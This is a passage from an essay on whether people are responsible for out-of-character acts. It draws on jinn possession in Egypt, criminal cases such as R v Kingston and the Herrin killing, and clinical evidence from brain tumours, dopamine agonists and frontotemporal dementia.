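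The Maimouna case supports him on the second point. The spirit kept her word, and so did he, although the woman through whom she spoke was in a trance. But the case involves only a promise about a ceremony. It does not show whether, if Maimouna had insulted a guest, people would have demanded amends from her or from Mohedja. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon makes amends himself, although he blames Zeus.

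### Possession, illness or self-deception in Cairo

Some people who live among believers in jinn dispute these explanations. *Possessed or Insane?* describes arguments that Vinea followed in Cairo over eighteen months in 2011 and 2012. On one television programme, a healer insisted that jinn can possess people, but a religious scholar, a psychiatrist and the presenter told him that such cases are mental disorders. They were arguing about whether jinn enter human bodies, on which Muslim scholars have long disagreed. The healer's critics could reject possession without denying the existence of jinn, which the Qur'an mentions.

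The healers Vinea met accepted that mental illness is real and claimed they could tell it from possession. One evening several men brought a shouting, dishevelled relative to a healer called Shaykh Usama. The man was hearing voices and thought his relatives wanted to harm him. Usama asked whether this happened when he heard the Qur'an or passed a mosque. The man's brother said it sometimes did, but it could happen at any time. Usama told them to go straight to the psychiatric hospital, and whispered to Vinea that the man had schizophrenia. Another healer judged by what the voices said. If they urged a person to sin, he suspected a jinni, and if they talked about the secret services, he suspected illness.

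These rules allow a healer to conclude in some cases that no jinni is involved. They do not show that one is present in the remaining cases, because a devout person's illness might easily get worse at prayer or take the form of voices urging him to sin.

*An emergent affliction in today's Egypt* (Vinea, 2018) reports observations of a healer, Shaykh Ibrahim, at work. He did not doubt that jinn exist, but he had become sceptical about most cases of possession. He claimed that 99 per cent of the people whom healers called possessed were suffering from *wahm*, a sincere but false belief in being possessed that produces real symptoms. Other healers attributed about 5 per cent of cases to *wahm* and pretence combined. Both figures rest only on healers' impressions of their own patients, and Ibrahim had a reputation as the expert on *wahm* to maintain.

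His test is more informative than his figure. He blindfolded the patient, warned her to bear any pain, and touched her head with an ordinary object, such as a desk diary or a clock. She would start to moan, her fingers or feet would stiffen, and occasionally a "jinni" would speak. He used no words from the Qur'an during this part, and he filmed it to show her afterwards. Then he played her a recording of a Qur'anic verse through headphones. The verse should have disturbed a jinni, but she sat quietly. In every session that Vinea observed, the patient had symptoms when touched with the object but not when she heard the recording.

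So suggestion was enough to produce the signs of possession in Ibrahim's patients. But they had chosen a healer famous for diagnosing *wahm*, and some already suspected they had it, so they may not be typical. The test also can't establish what caused the nightmares or pains that first brought them to a healer.

Ibrahim distinguished *wahm* from putting on an act, which helps with the case of the professor who says that something made him do it. His colleagues suspected that he was ill or lying, but he might instead be sincere and mistaken. Perhaps he was so horrified by what he had said that he concluded it hadn't come from him. In that case he isn't lying to the assistant, but he was in control and still owes her an apology.

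Families in Cairo often did not choose between the explanations. In Vinea's main example, a young man called Mustafa became withdrawn, stopped praying, had fits of anger and could not keep a job. His sister Maryam suspected that his former fiancée, a jealous neighbour, had bewitched him. Another sister and Maryam's husband thought he was mentally ill. The family took him to several healers and then to the psychiatric hospital, where doctors prescribed medication for schizophrenia. Maryam came to believe that jinn had caused the schizophrenia. Her husband blamed President Mubarak, whose regime, he said, was driving people mad with poverty and injustice. Maryam complained that neither the healers nor the psychiatrists had dealt with all of her brother's troubles, which included having no secure work.

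Vinea told a friend in Cairo that, as an anthropologist, she was neither interested in deciding whether someone was possessed or ill nor equipped to do so. Lambek similarly says that ethnography is not designed to describe Mohedja's state of mind. This limits what fieldwork can contribute to questions of responsibility. An anthropologist can record when people begin to talk of jinn, who disagrees, and whom they end up blaming. But if Mustafa shouted at his wife, fieldwork cannot show whether he could have stopped himself, which is what she would most need to know. Whether jinn exist is partly a question for philosophers. Rashed thinks that spirits could possess people only if minds or souls were separate from matter and able to act on it, which few philosophers now accept, although many other people do.

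### Complaints that nobody has made

A healer on Egyptian television recited the Qur'an over a woman until a jinni spoke and said that he was jealous. The healer later told the presenter that there had been no jinni, and that the woman was jealous about her husband but could not say so. He thought she was acting, while a friend of Vinea's who watched the programme thought she believed she was possessed.

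The anthropologist I. M. Lewis had built a theory on cases like this in *Ecstatic Religion* (1971). He argued that possession often allows people with little power, especially wives, to complain without being blamed for it. The spirit demands presents or better treatment, and the husband can give way without seeming to take orders from his wife. She gets some of what she wants, and nobody can call her greedy or disobedient, because the demands were the spirit's.

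If Lewis is right, people sometimes act in ways that look out of character for good reasons that they cannot safely admit. Critics accept that possession can work this way but doubt that Lewis's account explains much of it. Janice Boddy, who studied possession in northern Sudan, objected that explaining it by what women gain treats everything they do as a response to men. In a passage that Rashed quotes, she says possession concerns a person's whole relationship to the world, including their ethnic and moral identity. Mze Bunu, who told a worried household that their friends were safe, was not pressing any grievance of Mohedja's. Lewis's argument also has a gap, since a woman may benefit from possession without having become possessed for that reason.

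Powerless people do not always benefit, either. Rashed describes Fayza, a 38-year-old woman in Dakhla, whose troubles began when a man who had promised to marry her married someone else. She became aware of a male presence that told her she would die a spinster, and a healer said it was a jinni. She believed that a jealous cousin had sent it by magic, and sold her jewellery to pay healers and magicians to undo the spell. Her brother did not believe the cousin had done this. He began to restrict Fayza's movements, partly to save her money and partly because roaming at night was improper for a woman and a sign of madness.

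Kamal, a young man in the same oasis, did better. A healer told him that the presence he felt beside him was a Muslim jinni who would not hurt him. He learned to answer it with prayer, stopped running home in fear and began helping in the shops. He also accepted that he had a mental illness, and occasionally took psychiatric medication to help him sleep. Psychiatrists had diagnosed both him and Fayza with schizophrenia. Rashed thinks that Kamal regained some control because he dealt with the spirit himself, whereas Fayza relied on experts. We can't be sure from two cases, and Rashed notes that Kamal, unlike Fayza, was free to go out.

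### Who gains when reasons are explained away

In three of these cases, blaming a spirit led people to accuse another person, each time a woman, of sorcery: Fayza's cousin, Mustafa's former fiancée, and the wife whose husband loves her more than other men think proper. Blaming a spirit may spare the person who acted, but someone else can then be blamed on much weaker evidence. For example, the professor's assistants heard him shout, but nobody saw Fayza's cousin visit a magician.

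Blaming a jinni can also keep a devoted husband from being taken at his word. According to Rashed, it is nearly always other men who say that a jinni is behind his devotion. If he tells them that he does as his wife asks because he loves her and thinks she is usually right, they can treat this as another symptom. They can easily find out his reason, since he would happily give it, but they disapprove of it, and blaming a jinni saves them from having to argue with him.

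The same is true of a woman of thirty-two who turns down a suitor because she finds him dull. That is a reason, though her family may say there is none for rejecting such a man. If her relatives send for a healer, they can give the suitor's parents a polite explanation, but she loses the standing to refuse.

Homosexual desires are a more complicated case, because the person who has them is usually the one who blames a jinni. Doing so may benefit him a good deal, since he can speak of his desires and ask for help without accepting that they reflect on him. This resembles what Frankfurt called externalising a desire. But the father in Frankfurt's example, who suddenly wants to kill the son he loves, rejects the desire for the boy's sake. A man in Dakhla may reject his desire mainly because everyone around him says that nobody could really have it. Blaming a jinni protects him from shame without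 challenging the rule that makes his desire shameful.

Rashed grants that some readers will find these examples troubling, but denies that they differ in kind from what happens elsewhere, such as when parents blame a child's tantrum on tiredness. He may be right, but the consequences for the person whose behavior is explained this way vary a great deal. Parents will listen to a tired child again after a nap, while a family that blames a jinni every time a woman refuses a suitor may not listen to her until she accepts one.

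## Court decisions on people who acted out of character

A criminal court has to reach a verdict, whereas a family in Dakhla can go on disagreeing about whether a jinni caused someone's actions. Judges must also consider how their decision would apply to later defendants, some of whom will be lying. In *R v Kingston*, a man claimed he had committed a sexual offence only because someone had secretly drugged him. The Court of Appeal allowed him a defence, but the House of Lords reversed that decision.

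### R v Kingston

Barry Kingston, who was in his forties, admitted that he was sexually attracted to boys. According to Tan (1993), in *Law Report*, Kevin Penn arranged to blackmail him. Penn lured a fifteen-year-old boy to his flat, where the boy fell asleep after taking a drink and some cannabis. Penn then invited Kingston to abuse the boy, and photographed and taped him doing so. Penn had sedatives in his flat, and on the tape Kingston asks whether Penn has put something in his coffee.

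At his trial in 1992, Kingston said that Penn had drugged him, that he would not otherwise have assaulted the boy, and that he could not remember doing it. The judge told the jurors to acquit him if drugs had, or might have, prevented him from intending the assault. But he added that "a drugged intent is still an intent", and that forgetting an act afterwards is different from not intending it at the time. The jurors convicted Kingston by ten votes to two (European Commission of Human Rights, *Kingston v. the United Kingdom*, 1997), and he received a five-year sentence.

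The jurors had to convict if they were sure that he intended the assault, whatever they believed about the coffee, so the verdict doesn't show whether Penn had drugged him. The appeal judges were therefore considering how the law should apply if his story were true.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that the criminal law forbids acting on such desires but not having them. If Kingston acted on his only because Penn had secretly drugged him and removed his inhibitions, the fault was Penn's, and convicting Kingston would not serve the law's purpose. On this view, a man can intend an act without having a criminal intent. Once there was some evidence of secret drugging, the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant's intent was still criminal.

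The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed this decision in 1994. Lord Mustill admitted the instinctive appeal of not punishing people for acts that ultimately resulted from something outside their control. But he found no such principle in English law, as Tan (1994) explains in *Law Report*. *Mens rea*, or "guilty mind", refers to whatever state of mind the definition of an offence requires. This offence required an intention, and Kingston had one, whether or not he was morally to blame for having it. Lord Mustill found no binding precedent either. In 1835 a judge had remarked that a person made drunk by someone else's trick is not responsible, but he was not deciding that point.

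The Lords could still have created a new defence. Lord Mustill said that its novelty alone should not deter them, according to the case digest *Involuntary Intoxication not a General Defence*. But he pointed out that English law does not excuse people for an irresistible impulse that arises entirely within them, even though they may be no more at fault than Kingston. He also foresaw practical problems. Witnesses would have to describe the defendant's personality, pharmacists would have to say which drugs can weaken self-control, and some defendants would claim the defence falsely. He thought a judge could do more justice by adjusting the sentence than a jury could by choosing between guilty and not guilty.

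The Court of Appeal let the conviction stand in 1995. Kingston then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights that the Lords had abolished a defence that existed when he acted. The Commission rejected his complaint in 1997, finding that no court had established such a defence. The Crown Prosecution Service applies the rule to spiked drinks in its guidance on *Intoxication*, so people who would have behaved differently when sober are still guilty if they formed the required intention.

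Lord Mustill's comparison with internal impulses is less decisive than it looks, because if neither the drugged person nor the person with the impulse is at fault, that might be a reason to excuse both. The Court of Appeal's reasoning also has a gap. It depends on what Kingston would have done without the drug, but the mild professor would not have rebuked his assistant if the journal had accepted his paper, and nobody thinks this clears him. It matters more whether Kingston could still have stopped. He claimed that his desires had overridden his control, but Crosby (2013), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism in the Criminal Law*, takes the judgments to have found that he kept some control and knew he was doing wrong. If so, he was still responsible, though perhaps less to blame than a sober man.

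### An inclination that was already there

Crosby describes one reading on which Kingston acted out of character while he denied his desires and in character when he assaulted the boy. This reading assumes that people's settled dispositions are the ones they would act on if they had no self-control. That assumption is hard to accept because it implies that a man who restrains his temper every day is really violent. Self-control is itself a lasting disposition that reflects well on a person, so it belongs to character as much as the desire it restrains.

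The assault may therefore have been in character in one respect and out of character in another. Even on Kingston's account, the drug did not create the desire. A stable inclination motivated the assault, which is enough to meet the character condition on Hartman and Matheson's broad definition of a trait. But Kingston also said he would ordinarily have controlled himself, even with an unconscious boy in front of him. If that is true, people who knew him well, including those who knew about his desires, would not have expected him to act on them.

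Penn apparently expected Kingston to act as he did. His plan depended on what he knew of Kingston's desires and, if Kingston's story is true, on a guess that a drug would overcome Kingston's restraint. So Penn could predict an act that might astonish Kingston's friends.

### Choice or character

Legal theorists disagree about why people should be excused, and about whether Kingston should be. According to the choice theory, which Michael Moore has defended, people deserve punishment for choosing to do wrong when they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to choose otherwise. A serious threat excuses because it takes away the fair opportunity, and a severe mental illness may take away the capacity. According to the character theory, a wrongful act deserves punishment because of the bad character it shows, and an excuse is a reason not to infer a bad trait from the act. Crosby (2010) concludes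 in *Culpability, Kingston and the Law Commission* that choice theorists would not excuse Kingston, however difficult the drug had made his choice, and that only the character theory might.

Nicola Lacey has argued that people should not be criminally liable for acts that do not genuinely express their dispositions. Crosby replies that any theory is controversial if it clears someone of serious harm because the conduct was unlike them. She finds a narrower version in Antony Duff's *Criminal Attempts*, which excuses out-of-character conduct only when the circumstances would support a defence anyway because they impaired the person's capacity to act on values to which the person was truly committed. This version is more believable, but it excuses people mostly because their capacity was impaired, which brings it much closer to the choice theory.

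Victor Tadros limits the character theory to faults that show too little concern for other people's interests. For example, he thinks courts should convict bad doctors only if they are cruel, indifferent or insufficiently concerned about their patients. By that standard, Kingston's guilt would depend on whether the disregard he showed for the boy was his own or a temporary effect of the drug. Jurors would find this very hard to decide, because the assault looks the same either way.

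Choice theorists also have difficulty with Kingston's case. Peter Arenella, whose work Crosby discusses, objects that they define the capacity to choose in the abstract and ignore how much harder some people find it to obey the law. Nearly every sane adult has the capacity in this sense. Kingston may have had only a fraction of his normal ability to refrain, but unless he had lost it entirely, a simple test of capacity would not distinguish him from a sober man.

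In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner denies that excuses depend on acting out of character. A woman's first cowardly act is still cowardly and shows her in a cowardly light, though it does not yet make her a coward. Gardner thinks cowards are simply people who tend to act this way, so each cowardly act helps make someone a coward and isn't just evidence of a hidden trait. Moore had objected that this conception of character tells us little about the person, and Gardner answered that there is less to a person than most people imagine.

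He argues instead that people have an excuse when they have lived up to what others may rightly expect of them. He imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is going for a gun, panics and kills her. Whether he has an excuse depends on whether he was as level-headed as a soldier in that position should be, so the fact that he has always been inclined to panic does not excuse him.

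Applying Gardner's test would mean deciding how much self-restraint others may demand of a man whom somebody has secretly drugged. Most people would expect less than usual and might forgive him for shouting or breaking a window, but they would probably still expect him not to assault a child. This may explain why the Lords' decision seems less harsh than it would have if Kingston had only damaged property.

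### A defence for people blamelessly destabilised

G. R. Sullivan, a legal scholar, welcomed the Court of Appeal's decision. He has proposed a defence for people who act out of character after something has destabilised them through no fault of their own. The defence would cover secret drugging, and could also extend to an unforeseen reaction to a prescribed medicine. An unblemished past would not be enough, since an event must also explain why the person's usual self-control failed.

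Under Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code, people are not criminally responsible for conduct that resulted from intoxication they did not bring on themselves. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *8.5 Involuntary intoxication*, part of a guide for practitioners, illustrates the defence with the case of Peter Walsh, a young man tried in Queensland in 1984 under that state's own code. While celebrating a football win, Walsh drank from a glass that may have contained a hallucinogenic drug. He went home in the early hours, took a knife from the kitchen and called on a neighbour who had known him since childhood. He told her he was locked out, and he stabbed her repeatedly as she was fetching linen to make him a bed. He was acquitted on the ground that he had been unable to control himself or to appreciate that he was doing wrong.

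Walsh has a stronger case than Kingston. He had lost more control, and nothing in the guide's account suggests that he had ever wanted to hurt this woman, whereas Kingston already had the desire he acted on. According to the guide, someone like Walsh would probably lose his defence under later amendments to the Queensland code.

Any such defence is hard to prove. The effects of secret intoxication lie well outside common knowledge, so defendants will need expert witnesses in almost every case, according to the Australian guide. The federal code also does not define when intoxication counts as causing an offence. According to the guide, a substantial contribution may be enough, although this is arguably too little for a complete excuse. In Kingston's case, both the drug and his own desire would have contributed.

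Another danger is false claims, since it is easy to say that somebody spiked one's drink. But people can also lie about threats, and courts still hear those claims. Both the Court of Appeal in *Kingston* and the Australian code require some evidence of the intoxication before a jury may consider the defence. This requirement would discourage the weakest claims but do little against a well-prepared lie.

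I think the hardest objection to answer concerns reputation.

Defendants who plead that a drug made them do it are implying that they acted out of character. According to the Australian guide, this puts their character in issue, and the outcome will depend partly on their past record. If the same drug leads two men to attack strangers, a jury is less likely to believe the one with an old conviction for fighting, even though the drug may have affected both in the same way. Past conduct is relevant evidence, but a clean record can also reflect luck, money or never having attracted police attention. Sullivan's wider defence would make this problem worse wherever the destabilising event left no physical trace, because jurors would have to rely more on reputation.

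### Guilt and sentence

Lord Mustill's answer was to convict and then adjust the sentence. A sentence can reflect degrees of blame, much as the professor's assistants may resent him somewhat less because of the rejected paper. Gardner denies that acting out of character is an excuse, but accepts that, together with guilt or remorse, it can be a reason for mercy in sentencing.

A lighter sentence is not a full substitute for an acquittal. Crosby notes that the stigma of a conviction can itself be a punishment, which matters a great deal to someone who may have done nothing blameworthy. Lord Mustill's solution also works badly for murder, because English judges must impose a life sentence and can vary only the minimum time in prison.

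Federal judges in the United States once had a rule for out-of-character crimes. Sentencing guidelines give a range of sentences for each case, and a "departure" was a sentence outside that range on a ground the guidelines recognised. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) reproduces section 5K2.20, "Aberrant Behavior", which allowed a departure below the range in exceptional cases. The offence had to be a single occurrence or transaction that met the conditions below. The examples are invented, except for the fraud scheme, which comes from the Commission's notes.

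| Condition | Someone who would fail it |
|---|---|
| **A single occurrence or transaction** | A postal worker who steals from the mail on five separate days. |
| **No significant planning** | A person who runs a typical fraud scheme. |
| **Limited duration** | A clerk who hides a stolen payment by altering the accounts every week for a year. |
| **A marked deviation from an otherwise law-abiding life** | A first-time defendant who admits to years of undetected theft. |

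Someone who met all of these conditions still could not benefit if the offence caused serious injury or death, involved a gun or other dangerous weapon, or was serious drug trafficking. The rule also excluded most sexual offences and anyone with a previous felony conviction or other significant criminal behaviour. A postal worker with a clean record who impulsively stole the cash from one envelope might have qualified.

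Under the rule, judges assessed character mainly by past conduct. They had to consider whether the postal worker had obeyed the law, not whether he had always been a little greedy. An act can also be out of character without meeting the rule's conditions. If an honest bookkeeper spent a month planning her only theft, it would surprise everyone who knew her, but the planning would have disqualified her. The worry about reputation applies here too, because judges could consider a defendant's employment record and previous good works, which favours people with steady jobs and time to volunteer.

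A separate rule on diminished capacity, section 5K2.13, applied to people whose ability to understand or control their conduct was significantly impaired, if the impairment contributed substantially to the offence. Because the guidelines treated such impairment separately from acting out of character, the postal worker did not have to claim that anything was wrong with his mind.

The Commission deleted both rules, along with most other departures, on 1 November 2025. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges' overall use of departures had declined over the previous two decades. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges had relied increasingly on "variances", which are sentences outside the range, based on the broader factors that Congress has set out in statute. The Commission says it did not intend the deletion to change outcomes. Judges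 may still impose a lower sentence because an offence was brief, unplanned and out of character for the defendant.

### The killing of Bonnie Garland

A jury can partly excuse a killing, as in the case of Richard Herrin, which Brink used as an example against the character condition. In July 1977 Herrin, a Yale graduate, killed his girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, with a hammer while she slept at her parents' house in Scarsdale, New York. She had told him that she wanted to see other men. In 1978 a jury acquitted him of murder but convicted him of manslaughter, accepting that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. His sentence was eight and a third to twenty-five years.

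Under New York law, the jurors could reduce murder to manslaughter if, from the viewpoint of someone in Herrin's situation, there was a reasonable explanation or excuse for his emotional disturbance. They did not have to decide whether the killing was out of character. They evidently thought Herrin deserved a less serious conviction, but they did not excuse him. A court that strictly followed Lacey's principle would have to acquit Herrin if the killing really did not express his dispositions.

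Herrin's case also gives the objection about reputation some force. Members of the Catholic community at Yale who knew him supported him and helped him get bail. Their evidence that he was gentle may well have been sincere, but Garland could not give her own account of him, and a defendant with fewer connections might have had nobody to speak for him.

### Pleas of possession

In 1981 a defendant in Connecticut, Arne Johnson, tried to plead not guilty because of demonic possession. Johnson, who was nineteen, had stabbed his landlord, Alan Bono, to death in the town of Brookfield. His girlfriend's family believed that a demon had entered him while he was helping with attempts to exorcise her younger brother. The judge, Robert Callahan, refused to allow the plea because, he ruled, nobody could prove such a defence in court. Johnson's lawyer argued self-defence instead, and the jury convicted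 Johnson of manslaughter.

Johnson's lawyer would have needed to prove the kind of possession as well as the demon's existence. If the demon had only tempted Johnson or weakened his restraint, as in some pathogenic possession, his position would have been much like Kingston's. Penn was undoubtedly real, and the Lords still held that Kingston was guilty if he had intended the assault. If the demon had replaced Johnson as the one who acted, as in executive possession, Johnson himself would have had no intention for which he could be punished.

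English courts have treated a belief in possession as evidence of illness. In 1974 Michael Taylor, from Ossett in Yorkshire, killed his wife a few hours after clergymen had spent the night trying to exorcise him. A jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and he went to a secure hospital. The clergymen and the jury could agree that he was not in control of himself, but the verdict required a disorder of the mind rather than possession by a demon.

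In 1897, an Ontario court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Machekequonabe, an Ojibwe man who had killed his foster father. He was guarding his community against a wendigo, a cannibal spirit that he believed could take human form, and his foster father was the figure he mistook for one and shot. Unlike Johnson, he did not claim that a spirit had acted through him. His plea was closer to Oedipus's, since he knew that he was shooting someone but was mistaken about whom. People who shared his beliefs could have understood his act, and even thought it brave.

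### Animals and their keepers

When an animal hurts someone, courts may consider its character in deciding whether its keeper must pay. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Animals Act 1971 generally makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, liable for harm it does, even if that particular animal has always been gentle. If the animal belongs to a species not classed as dangerous, such as dogs or horses, the injured person must show three things. First, the animal was likely to cause that kind of harm unless restrained, or any such harm it caused was likely to be severe. Second, that likelihood was due to characteristics that are unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. Third, the keeper knew of those characteristics.

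So the owner of a dog known to attack people in uniform will probably have to pay if it bites a postman, but has a better chance of avoiding liability if the dog has never shown aggression. But the words "in particular circumstances" extend the rule well beyond unusually bad-tempered animals. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field, and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the keepers were liable, even though any normal horse may bolt when terrified.

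The traditional American "one bite" rule makes dog owners liable if they knew, or should have known, that their dog was dangerous. Owners can be liable even for a first bite, because earlier lunging or snapping can be enough warning. Many states now have statutes that make owners liable for bites whatever the dog has done before.

A clean record thus helps dog owners and human defendants for different reasons. A postal worker's clean record suggests that his first theft reveals little about him. The owner of a dog that bites for the first time can use its record to show that he had no warning, and whether the bite reveals the dog's true nature hardly matters to his defence. Nobody asks whether the dog deserves blame. If a court orders the owner to muzzle it or have it put down, it does so to protect people.

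## Clinical cases of sudden change in conduct

Courts often have only a defendant's word that something changed him, but doctors can sometimes find the cause, such as a tumour, a drug or brain degeneration. The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the best-known case of this kind in 2003.

### A tumour that grew back

Their patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher with no record of sexual interest in children. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, which retells the case, he developed a strong interest in pornography, including child pornography, and was convicted of child molestation after making sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He eventually went into hospital with a headache. There he had trouble with his balance, seemed unconcerned when he urinated on himself, and asked female nurses for sex. He also said he was afraid he would rape his landlady.

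A scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eye socket that helps people restrain their impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, he regained control of his body. He completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and went home, because he no longer seemed a threat to his stepdaughter. About a year later the headache came back and he began secretly collecting pornography. Another scan showed the tumour had regrown, and after further treatment his symptoms eased again.

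This sequence is much better evidence than a single recovery would have been. If his conduct had improved only once, the conviction or the programme might have explained it. Neither explains why he relapsed as the tumour grew back.

It is less clear what the tumour did to the schoolteacher. Burns told CBS News that it might have released urges the man already had (*Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*). *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviews 64 cases in which people became sexually interested in children after a neurological illness or injury. Joyal thinks such cases look more like general impulsiveness or heightened sexuality than a new sexual interest. The schoolteacher fits that description quite well, since he also pursued nurses and feared what he might do to his landlady.

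The evidence about his self-control is mixed. His fear of committing rape suggests that he knew it would be wrong and doubted he could stop himself. But he collected pornography in secret, so he could still hide what he was doing. He may have had enough control to wait until nobody was looking, but too little to resist an immediate opportunity.

### Other brain lesions

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 patients in the medical literature whose crimes had a clear relationship in time to a brain lesion (an area of damage). Fifteen had no recorded criminal behaviour before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment for it. Twelve had committed violent crimes, such as assault, rape and murder.

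The lesions were in different parts of the brain, so Darby and colleagues looked for a network that connected them. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain map, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site. For all 17 lesions, these regions included the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. The resulting network overlapped with regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions or think about other people's minds, but not with those for empathy or cognitive control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing was uncertain, gave nearly the same map.

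Darby and colleagues mapped what the damaged areas are normally connected to. They did not scan the patients' brain activity or test their moral judgement, and there are now serious doubts about the mapping method. The map can therefore at most suggest that the lesions damaged the patients' moral thinking and left their self-control intact.

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out that lesion network mapping always uses the same table of connections in healthy brains. Researchers take the rows that correspond to each lesion and average them. If the lesions are widely scattered, the average mostly shows which regions are well connected in general. Randomly placed lesions therefore produced maps very similar to those published for particular disorders. Darby and colleagues compared their lesions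 with 63 others that had caused different symptoms, but van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that such comparisons add little.

A later study using the same method also gives a different impression of self-control. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped 61 lesions that preceded new aggression. They found two groups and linked one, which included 25 patients with reported criminal behaviour, to disinhibition and poor self-control. Darby was one of the researchers, and 29 of the patients had appeared in an earlier study of lesions and crime. These maps are too uncertain for a court to use in deciding which capacity a defendant has lost. The patients' histories are better evidence because they don't depend on the maps.

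Even a good case history may be impossible to complete. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, left a note asking for an autopsy to find a physical cause of his violent urges. The autopsy revealed a small brain tumour. According to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a connection between the tumour and the killings. Because Whitman was dead, surgeons could not remove the tumour to see whether the urges went away.

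### A medicine and a dementia

A series of case reports also cannot show how many people with similar damage never offend. According to an expert comment from the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to write up a case only if they find a link with a lesion. A patient who has a tumour in the same place but does not offend is therefore unlikely to appear in a journal. Estimating the risk requires studies of whole groups of patients.

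Some of the clearest evidence from groups of patients concerns dopamine agonists. These drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that people with Parkinson's disease lack, and help them to move. They can also lead to impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease* (2025) puts the proportion of all Parkinson's patients affected at 6 to 45 per cent. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) cites a large study that found impaired impulse control in 17 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists, and another in which more than half had such problems at some time within five years. Few patients mention the problem unless someone asks, so studies that rely on volunteered reports will miss many cases.

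Parkinson's disease itself might explain some of this. But doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists for pituitary adenomas, which are benign growths on a gland below the brain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) found that the odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.39 times as high in patients with these growths who took the drugs as in people who did not. The link was clearest for heightened sexuality, while the result for gambling was compatible with no effect. The studies were observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but Parkinson's disease cannot explain the result.

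Frontotemporal dementia is a disease in which the frontal and temporal lobes waste away. Its behavioural variant often alters a person's manners, judgement and concern for others well before it affects memory. In *Criminal minds in dementia*, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025) combined 14 studies of offending in dementia and related diseases. On average, about 53 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant had offended, compared with about 12 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Most offenders with frontotemporal dementia had no earlier record.

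These percentages are not rates of serious crime, as the table makes clear.

| Patients | Proportion affected | What researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traumatic brain injury** | About 9% | Violence or crime | Darby and colleagues |
| **Frontal lobe injury** | 14% | Violence or crime | Darby and colleagues |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | About 12% | Anything from urinating in public to homicide | Schroeter and colleagues |
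| **Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia** | About 53% | Anything from urinating in public to homicide | Schroeter and colleagues |
| **Parkinson's disease, on dopamine agonists** | 17% | Impaired impulse control, which need not involve a crime | *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* |

The figure for the behavioural variant comes from only 339 patients, and most offences in the dementia studies were minor. Researchers in Finland compared medical and police records and found that people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease offended more than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis their offending fell, in most groups to below the general rate. Perhaps their families watched them more closely, or the disease left them less able to offend.

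An illness can go unrecognised during the years when people are most likely to blame the patient for its effects. Schroeter and colleagues recommend that doctors consider dementia when someone first offends in middle age. But dementia is rare at that age, and most people who first behave badly then don't have it.

### From cause to excuse

The fact that the tumour caused the schoolteacher's conduct is not enough to show that he was blameless. All conduct has causes, including causes in the brain, and people are still to blame for much of it. The legal scholar Stephen Morse uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that causation is in itself an excuse.

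A disease excuses people because of what it does to them, so calling a tumour an abnormal cause does little to settle whether a patient is to blame. A harmless growth might make a shy man more talkative, and he might then tell a cruel story about a colleague to amuse people at a party. If he knew the story was cruel and could easily have told another, he is to blame for telling it, even though he would have said nothing without the growth. Observers therefore need to know whether the disease removed the patient's control, changed what he valued, or released an inclination he already had.

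A loss of control is the most straightforward excuse, and it can be partial. But difficulty alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who don't bother to get up early for work or mark badly written essays are still responsible, even though these things take effort. It also describes Chandra Sripada's proposal that addiction often impairs control by distorting how things look to a person. For example, relief from taking the drug looks greater than it is, and life without it looks bleaker. The person sometimes corrects these impressions but often fails to. Something similar might happen to a patient on a dopamine agonist who keeps seeing the next bet as promising. He may have an excuse if he can seldom see through the illusion, even if he feels no overwhelming urge to gamble.

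A change of values is harder to assess. A woman with early frontotemporal dementia might take things from a neighbour's house because she no longer cares how the neighbour feels. On views that tie responsibility to what a person cares about, the theft may well express who she now is. If the disease has also left her unable to understand why the neighbour's feelings matter, she should be exempt from blame. If she understands but does not care, she resembles an ordinary selfish person, who no more chose his upbringing than she chose her disease.

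One difference is that he has usually had years to notice his selfishness and do something about it, while she has had only a few months. Fischer and Ravizza can make sense of this difference. They hold that people are responsible for an act only if the mechanism behind it is their own, and they think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for what it leads them to do. A disease may change how a person decides long before the person has had any chance to do this.

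If the illness released an old inclination, the desire was the patient's own, as it was in *Kingston*. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two men whose sexual interest in children appeared late in life, and suggests that brain disease may unmask a predisposition. Likewise, Parkinson's patients who had addictive traits before treatment are more likely to develop impulse-control disorders. Whether patients are to blame for acting on an old desire still depends mostly on how much self-control the illness left them.

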